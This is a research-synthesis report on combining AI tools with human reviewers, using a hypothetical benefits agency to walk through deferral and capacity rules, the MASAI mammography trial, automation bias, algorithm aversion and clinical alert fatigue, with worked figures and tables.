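Suppose a specialist decides 95% of self-employed people's claims and 90% of employees' claims correctly, while a generalist decides 70% and 88% correctly. The specialist is better at both, but cannot review everything. If the two types are equally common and each reviewer takes half of the claims, sending the self-employed claims to the specialist gives an accuracy of 91.5%, compared with about 86% when claims are assigned at random.

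In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) turned this idea into a general rule for assigning tasks to people and AI models. The aim is to get as many tasks right as possible while keeping each reviewer to a fixed long-run share of the work. They proved that the best policy subtracts a "shadow price" from each reviewer's expected accuracy and gives the task to the reviewer with the highest result. With a shadow price of 10 points on the specialist's time, the generalist gets the employee's claim (88 against 80) and the specialist gets the self-employed one (85 against 70). Their software learns each reviewer's strengths from results and raises a reviewer's shadow price when they have had more than their share.

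They tested the method on image, text and tabular datasets, using AI models and labels that a person had previously given to noisy images, so no live reviewer took part. It made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares, which is a weak comparison. The method assumes that the right answer arrives immediately, which rarely happens in a benefits office. Finding out what each reviewer is good at can also take many queries to experts, though DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, matched standard training with fewer than 40% of the usual number.

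Specialisation makes a team more fragile. The 650 claims with shared bank accounts need about 1.4 reviewers. If the agency trains only two people to handle them and one goes on leave for a month, the other can review 480, and the remaining 170 have to wait even if other reviewers are idle. It is safer to train a few more people than the average workload requires.

### Letting the backlog move the threshold

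The agency can't use a fixed long-run share to decide what to do on an unusually busy day. When the queue is long, each new claim delays others, and the agency can add the cost of that delay to the cost of a review. If the delay from one more claim does £50 of harm, a review effectively costs £70 instead of £20. Review is then worthwhile only for claims with a probability of being invalid between 0.13 and 0.69, instead of between 0.07 and 0.78. The agency would stop sending reviewers the claims with mismatched earnings, about 11% of which are invalid, until the queue got shorter.

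Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, developed a rule of this kind for social media, where review capacity is scarce. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every four million monthly posts. In the model, the AI provisionally keeps or removes each post. It then estimates the harm a wrong decision would do over the time people are likely to view the post, and sends it for review only if a weighted version of that harm exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. Reviewers take the next post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long each type takes to review.

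The aim is to minimise the total harm from wrong decisions and delays. Lykouris and Weng proved that leaving every decision to the AI, or sending every post to people, can do much worse than their rule when posts stay in view for a long time. In a simulation where review capacity regularly fell by more than three-quarters, their rule stayed close to the best achievable result, unlike rules that ignored the queue. They assumed that reviewers are always right and did not test the rule with real reviewers.

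In another of their simulations, 95% of one type of post was harmful, but a simpler version of the algorithm never learned this. It sent none of those posts for review because the other type always had a longer queue. The researchers solved this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type the algorithm knew little about.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can pass questions to an expert. They minimise the total penalty from wrong answers, expert reviews and waiting. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and the expert has a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round. In the final round, passing a question to the expert is worthwhile if the queue is empty and the model is less than 69% likely to be right.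 With four questions already in the queue, that threshold drops to 35%.

The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first and can be measured only on the questions the system passes to the expert. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system use a lower estimate of accuracy than the evidence so far suggests. If an early estimate were too high, the system would stop passing questions to the expert, and the estimate would never be corrected.

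They tested this with small language models on mathematics and medical questions, measuring confidence by how many of 20 answers agreed. On the medical questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 agreed. Treating the level of agreement as the probability of being right led to at least 20 times the avoidable cost of their best method. They simulated the queue, and their "expert" always gave the dataset's correct answer.

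Both methods would be awkward for a public agency. Two people with identical claims could get different treatment because one applied on a busy day, and a fraudster who knew this could wait for one. The agency could limit both problems by changing its thresholds at most once a month and never lowering the threshold for blocking when reviewers are busy.

### Reviewers who get tired

A tired reviewer may add less than the formulas assume. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that takes into account how many cases a person has already reviewed in a session before sending another. They assume that accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then falls as cases accumulate, and recovers only between sessions. The system maximises the combined accuracy of the person and the AI while keeping the person's workload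 within set limits.

The method outperformed others that assume constant accuracy on four image datasets, but all the people were simulated. In one set of simulations, accuracy peaked at 80–100% and fell to 40–50% within a session of 200 images. The simulated people's accuracy also followed the same kind of curve the method was built to handle, and they found every image equally difficult. The experiments show that a system can exploit fatigue that follows this pattern, but they don't show that real reviewers tire this way.

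The imaginary agency's reviewers each see about 23 claims a day, so a curve based on hundreds of quick image decisions probably would not fit them. The agency could start by comparing error rates at different times of day, then schedule more breaks if the rates rise.

### Second readers and the Swedish screening trial

An agency with spare capacity has to decide which claims to review a second time. The imaginary agency's reviewers stop 1,215 claims a month, 495 of them valid. If a second reviewer with the same 10% error rates checked all 1,215 before the agency stopped them, only about 50 valid claims would still be stopped, but 72 more invalid ones would be released. This would take about 300 hours a month, or two and a half reviewers. The second reviewer may well make the same mistakes as the first, but even if they caught only half of the wrongful stops, the extra review would still be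 worthwhile.

A queue with two reviewers per case needs a way to settle disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in the German breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which a high enough AI score sent a mammogram to the conference even if neither radiologist had selected it.

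The best field evidence on using a score to allocate human attention comes from another screening trial, MASAI, at four sites in southwest Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening, and Lund University notes that radiologists are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

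Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) compares these results with the trial's earlier analyses.

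| | AI support, one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the other group. If every mammogram in the other group was read twice, about 12% of those in the AI group were.

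The trial was designed to show that AI support would not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out an increase above 20%, but the lower rate could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that AI support increased the share of cancers found (p = 0.031). None of the analyses measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm), so it is unclear how much the additional detections helped patients.

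The trial also changed two things at once. Women in the AI group had fewer readers on average, and those readers could see the software's scores and marks. The higher detection rate may come entirely from seeing the scores and marks, so the trial cannot show what the allocation rule would do without them.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that 87% of the cancers detected by screening scored 10 with the version of the software used in MASAI. Under the Swedish rule, the other 13% would have had only one reader, who might have missed some of them. A newer version reduced the share scoring below 10 to 6.5%. With either version, only about 45% of interval cancers scored 10, so if only high scores went to a second reader, most of the cancers that screening misses would still have only one.

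MASAI supports using a score to decide which mammograms get a second reader, but it did not test removing the first reader. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, whereas the imaginary agency pays 94,250 unmarked claims a month without anyone looking at them. Within its review queue, the agency would come closest to MASAI's approach by giving every held claim one reviewer and adding a second for claims with the highest scores or the most serious consequences.

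## When reviewers accept a wrong output

The imaginary agency assumes that its reviewers confirm 10% of the tool's wrong marks. It can't check this figure in its own records, because those records count a mark as correct whenever a reviewer confirms it. Researchers can measure the rate by showing qualified people outputs that the researchers know to be wrong. In most of these experiments, people accept far more than 10% of the wrong outputs.

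### A wrong grade next to the right answers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to check one grade each. Every teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. The suggested grade was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers also randomised whether the grade supposedly came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

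A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away from the fair grade. The table shows the average difference between the teachers' grades and the fair grade.

| Suggested grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Some of each kind of error remained under both labels. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the remaining error in harsh grades by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. For lenient grades, the difference between the labels could easily be chance. The largest remaining errors were in the lenient grades under both labels, although the paper concentrates on the harsh grades labelled as AI.

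No group graded the work without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error might have occurred anyway. The teachers' grades for a sample exercise earlier in the survey had a standard deviation of more than two points, and some teachers may dislike giving anyone a 2. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between labels, because it applies to both groups equally.

There is only weak evidence for Goulas and colleagues' view that teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the grade was too harsh. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and the rest were also uncertain.

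The task was unusually easy because a teacher only had to count the correct answers. The stakes were also low, since no real student was involved and each completed survey earned €0.50 for charity. A benefits reviewer has more reason to be careful but seldom has a list of the right answers.

### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found much larger effects among 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and classified them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for every mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

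| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. They still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

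The fall from 80% to 20% overstates the harm. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have classified half of the mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points and the right ones raised it by 30. Some neighbouring categories also lead to the same care, so a wrong category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

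Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Its high error rate, 30% of the main set, was also unrealistic, but a more accurate system would not necessarily make readers more careful. Earlier research found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

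A later experiment by Pesapane and colleagues used a real AI system and subtler errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers changed 30% of the system's recommendations by one category without telling the six participating radiologists. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw it first and in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it second.

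If the agency's reviewers accepted wrong marks at that rate, they would stop about 1,790 valid claims a month instead of 495. But that rate may not apply to the agency, because accepting the AI's category put a reviewer only one step off on a scale, whereas the agency's reviewers decide whether to stop someone's money.

### When the software marks nothing

A tool that marks suspicious cases can mislead reviewers by leaving a case unmarked as well as by marking one wrongly. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared the two kinds of error using ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first examined 60 cases without AI, then six weeks later examined the same cases with commercial software that marked suspicious areas and scored each one. The researchers deliberately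 included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly marked.

On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. The readers did better with AI on the 14 healthy women the software wrongly marked, and the typical reader correctly cleared five or six of them, compared with three without AI.

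The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This fits the idea that they searched less carefully, but a 6% drop is probably too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. They may also have seen a suspicious area and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

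The same habit could explain why readers cleared more healthy women. If readers worried less about unmarked areas, they would recall fewer women for further tests, whether or not the women had cancer. The scores may also have reassured them, since a reader may take a score of 35 out of 100 as evidence that the marked area is probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it.

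Every reader worked without AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate these effects from the effect of reading the cases a second time. The readers also had little experience using AI, as Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Regular users might learn which cancers the software tends to miss, or might come to trust it more.

Wrong marks can also do harm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the software had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it, and the very experienced readers' results did not change. Experience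 may therefore protect people from a wrong mark better than from a missing one.

People have good reason to relax when a tool marks nothing, because the tool is usually right. At the imaginary agency, 1% of all claims are invalid, but only about 0.2% of unmarked ones are. Suppose a reviewer finds a kind of odd wage slip that is 20 times as common in invalid claims as in valid ones. Without the tool's result, the claim would have about a 17% chance of being invalid and would be worth a full review. If the tool had left it unmarked, the chance would be only 4%, and the agency should pay the claim.

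The 4% is correct only if the tool catches invalid claims with odd wage slips as often as it catches other invalid claims. If it doesn't examine wages, it is no more likely to mark those claims than valid ones, so the lack of a mark is no reassurance about the wage slip, and the chance is still about 17%. The reviewer's screen may look the same in both cases, and also if the tool crashed before checking anything. A mark can also direct attention to the wrong place, since a reviewer who opens a claim because of a shared bank account may not look closely at the earnings.

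This affects any attempt to find out what the tool misses. Suppose reviewers checked all the agency's unmarked claims, knowing they were unmarked, and never mistook a valid claim for an invalid one. If they found only 78 of the 200 invalid claims (39%), the agency would conclude that its tool catches 91% of invalid claims, when the true figure is 80%. DWP avoids giving staff this false reassurance by mixing low-risk requests into the queue without identifying them.

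A tool can make reviewers worse at finding the few problems it misses and still help them find more overall. Taib and colleagues chose their cases so that the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers, a much higher share than in the Norwegian screening data, where 13% of detected cancers fell below the top score. In the Swedish trial, readers found more cancers with AI than without. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study, published a week after Taib's in the same journal, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

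### Call workers who overrode faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how people respond to wrong outputs at work. Call workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that used administrative records to score each call from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicted a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

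The county later discovered that its database had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. Many scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool.

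The workers had paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among calls whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also caught many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They investigated calls that should have been labelled mandatory about equally often, however low the displayed score was.

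The investigators' later decisions suggest the workers were right to be concerned. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory. The second rate was lower, as it should have been, but workers still opened many investigations that a correct score would not have prompted. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway, because workers investigated 45% of calls overall and had reasons for concern besides the score.

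This is the reverse of the pattern in Taib's experiment, where the software's misses made readers less accurate and its wrong marks did not. The mammogram readers could only look at the same image again if they disagreed with the software, while the call workers had information from outside the system. They had heard the call, and they could open the original records, where the entries that the model had received as zeros were still correct. A worker could therefore find any earlier reports about a child, regardless of the score.

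De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records themselves. They also saw only a score, not its inputs. Seeing the inputs might have helped them notice the fault, but it might also have persuaded them that they did not need to open the records. The researchers could not test either explanation, and they did not establish whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

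The form of the output may have helped too. A call worker who sees a score of 12 still has to decide what to do. The teachers and radiologists saw a proposed answer on the same scale as their own, so they could adopt it without doing the task.

Nobody randomised the errors in this study, so calls with faulty scores may have differed from the rest, for example by involving families with longer records and more obvious problems. The study's advantage over the experiments is that the workers were making real decisions about children and did not know that anyone would study how they responded to wrong scores.

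### Accepting too much and using too little

Several studies have found algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people reject a system's output when they would do better to follow it. Researchers measure automation bias on cases where the system is wrong and algorithm aversion on cases where it is right, so the same reviewer can show both.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) measured both in an experiment with mammograms from 220 women. Four radiologists made 1,760 checks of first readings by either AI software or one of five other radiologists.

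| First reading | Number | Second reader left it wrong or made it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 (62%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 201 (51%) |
| Correctly found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found no cancer | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The second readers left 233 of the 446 wrong readings (52%) uncorrected and changed 68 of the 1,314 right ones (5%) to wrong ones. The checks were still worthwhile, because they corrected 213 errors and introduced 68. The readers corrected a smaller share of the misses (38%) than of the false alarms (49%).

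Second readers deferred less to AI than to colleagues. When first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Most of this advantage came from correcting the AI's false alarms. But second readers also dismissed 13 correctly detected cancers, all of them found by the AI. Final accuracy was lower after an AI reading (81%) than after a colleague's (85%), because the AI had raised more false alarms.

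Reviewers also under-use AI in live screening. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which covered 54,991 women, the radiologists' consensus conference recalled 14.2% of the women marked by only one radiologist but 4.6% of those marked only by the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Among the recalled women, 3.4% of those marked by only one radiologist and 22% of those marked only by the AI had cancer.

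A panel that recalls only the most worrying cases will find cancer in a larger share of them, so the 22% does not by itself show that the radiologists were too sceptical. The number of cancers found per mark is a better comparison. For every 1,000 marks by the AI alone, the panel recalled 46 women and found about ten cancers. For every 1,000 marks by one radiologist alone, it recalled 142 women and found about five. The AI's marks were therefore at least twice as likely to indicate a cancer that the panel would find, yet they led to recall a third as often. Only later follow-up can show how many cancers the panel dismissed.

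Teachers accepted harsh grades more often when the grades were labelled as coming from an AI, while Sossavi's radiologists corrected AI more readily than they corrected people. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong medical advice lowered accuracy equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). What reviewers believe about a source's reliability probably matters more than whether it is a machine. Sossavi's radiologists had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which the teachers did not have.

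An experiment on identifying military aircraft supports this explanation. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, ten aircraft to classify as friendly or hostile, then let them change most of their answers after advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so these descriptions did not indicate how good the advice was.

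The study also compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who changed their answers almost twice as often. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. But the public had classified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the cadets had classified 77%. People who are practically guessing have good reason to take advice, so the difference may reflect skill at the task as much as attitudes to AI.

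De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, while most studies of algorithm aversion involve forecasts, such as future sales or whether a defendant will reoffend. Forecasts are sometimes wrong even when the system works perfectly, and people who see those errors may lose confidence in it. A benefits agency does both kinds of work. It checks matters of record, such as whether a claimant earned £400 last month, and uses fraud scores to predict what an investigation would find.

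Reviewers may also accept a wrong output because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The Allegheny workers often overrode mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so effort does not decide the outcome when a reviewer has a strong reason to disagree.

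Higher stakes might explain why the call workers were more careful than the teachers, since the call workers' decisions could affect a child's safety and the teachers' decisions affected nobody. But the groups also differed in training, information and time, and none of the experiments varied the stakes alone. High stakes don't always make people use a system well. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft.

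**Independent evidence.** This factor has the most direct experimental support. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that professional radiologists did not perform better on average when given AI predictions, but did when given contextual information about the patient. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

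That second mistake can lead to over-acceptance and helps explain how both problems occur together. If a radiologist and the software both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be too confident when the software agrees and may still give the software too little weight when it disagrees. Similarly, a caseworker who finds a claim suspicious adds little to the fraud model's score if both relied on the same claim form. Calling the claimant's employer could add much more.

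The teachers had the list of correct answers in front of them, but having the evidence is not enough. Reviewers also have to use it to reach their own answer, which the call workers had long practice in doing.

How much harm reviewers do by confirming wrong marks or rejecting right ones depends on the queue. Suppose one of the agency's reviewers confirms 95% of right marks and 30% of wrong ones, while another confirms 60% of right marks and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows the monthly cost of mistakes if all the reviewers behaved like the first or the second, at £1,000 for each invalid claim paid and £500 for each valid claim stopped.

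| Queue | Reviewers who accept too much | Reviewers who accept too little |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,750 marked claims, 14% invalid | £783,000 | £444,000 |
| About 940 claims left after a second automated check, 75% invalid | £70,000 | £290,000 |

Most marks in the original queue are wrong, so accepting too many is the worse error. After the second check, most are right, and reviewers who had learned to distrust the old tool would release 284 invalid claims a month. An agency that improves its tool therefore needs to tell reviewers how much more often the marks are now right.

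## When reviewers stop attending to flags

People in the experiments on wrong outputs had to answer every case. A flag doesn't require an answer, so a busy person can dismiss it in a second. Alert fatigue is the decline in appropriate responses to alerts as their number grows. Most of the evidence on it comes from hospitals, where prescribing software has warned doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses since at least the early 2000s, usually without blocking the order.

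### How often doctors override medication alerts

*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues) covers 34 studies of warnings about drugs that interact. Across the studies, doctors overrode (ignored or did not act on) between 55% and 98% of these alerts. In the largest study, at ten US sites, they overrode 2.8 million of 3.1 million (91%). The rates vary partly because the studies defined overrides differently and the hospitals' software warned about different interactions.

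In the newest meta-analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate varied much more across the studies, from 3.2% to over 90%.

Alerts that need no answer may do even worse. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study of one specialty hospital, found that reminders, the lowest level of alert, stopped only 517 of 52,146 questionable prescriptions (1%), while warnings stopped 54% and mandatory alerts 97%. The hospital used reminders for some of its less serious concerns, which explains part of the difference.

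An override can be the right decision, for example if the patient has taken both drugs together for years or the doctor plans to monitor the risk. In one group of outpatient clinics, software issued 157,483 alerts over three years and clinicians overrode 82,889 of them (53%). Researchers then checked 600 of the overrides against patients' records and judged about half appropriate. If that sample was representative, clinicians wrongly overrode about 39,000 alerts, a quarter of the total.

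The average combines types of alert that differ greatly. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review that includes these clinics, describes the differences.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
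| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A manager who saw only the override rates could not have detected this difference.

Judgements about whether an override was appropriate are uncertain too. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts and judged 68% appropriate, compared with 12% in the other study. It apparently drew on the same alerts, since it covers the same three years and its total of 24,849 matches the number of interaction alerts in the larger set. It sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so one might expect a smaller share of the overrides to be appropriate. The two groups of researchers probably applied different standards, perhaps about whether a doctor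 who promised to monitor a patient had to have done so for the override to count as appropriate.

Wrong overrides harm some patients. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. But this means a doctor who wrongly overrides an alert will usually see nothing bad happen.

### What a high override rate can mean

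Doctors may override most alerts because the alerts are poor, because the doctors have stopped reading them, or for both reasons. Suppose three hospitals each issue 1,000 alerts and doctors override 900 at each.

| | Right alerts | Right alerts overridden | Wrong alerts overridden | Overrides that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alerts, careful doctors | 100 | 0 | 900 | 100% |
| Better alerts, inattentive doctors | 500 | 400 | 500 | 56% |
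| Poor alerts, doctors who don't read them | 200 | 180 | 720 | 80% |

Doctors at the third hospital accept one alert in ten at random and override the rest. Because 80% of the alerts are wrong, 80% of their overrides are appropriate. A high share of appropriate overrides therefore doesn't prove that doctors are paying attention either. A better sign is whether they override a larger share of the wrong alerts than of the right ones, and measuring that requires checking the alerts they accepted as well.

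*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar comparison between types of alert. Fatigue is a likely explanation if doctors override every type about equally often, but if the rates differ, doctors are still distinguishing between alerts, though perhaps badly. Override rates at the outpatient clinics ranged from 24% to 85%, and Ray and colleagues think clinicians there may have underestimated interaction alerts especially. If so, making the severity of an interaction clearer might work better than issuing fewer warnings.

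Overrides at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, look more like a case of fatigue. Its software issued 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of all alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

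The alerts were also poor. Only 10% were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, usually after the allergy had been recorded.

Prescribers overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no record of taking the drug and 98.9% of the others. If they had been relying on that history, the first rate should have been noticeably lower. The comparison is imperfect because some patients may have taken the drug elsewhere. But physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often anticipate an alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. The hospital seems to have both problems, and the first probably caused much of the second.

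### How people learn to dismiss alerts

When most alerts are wrong, dismissing one is a reasonable bet. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of 382 medication alerts, of which only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may have been higher overall. A doctor who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right 93% of the time and saved the time needed to read them, but would also have missed the 28 relevant ones.

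Reviewers may also dismiss even a correct and important flag if it interrupts another task. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. One gave the example of a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status.

Reviewers can start to dismiss flags automatically when the flags are repeated. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). The clinicians received 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years. They were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase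 in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

The first result implies that an extra reminder may not increase the number clinicians accept. They typically received about three reminders per visit and accepted about 20%, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. But the result compares different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients and less time for each reminder.

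"Fatigue" may be a misleading word for this, because the number of alerts and the share that contain nothing new seem to matter more than how hard people are working. Ancker and colleagues found no link between alert acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had. The evidence on whether responses decline over time is mixed. Clinicians in their study did not gradually stop responding to six newly introduced reminders, but in an earlier study that they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

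### Why rare problems are easy to miss

People also miss more problems when problems are rare, even if they look at every case. In the laboratory study *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In an airport-security game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

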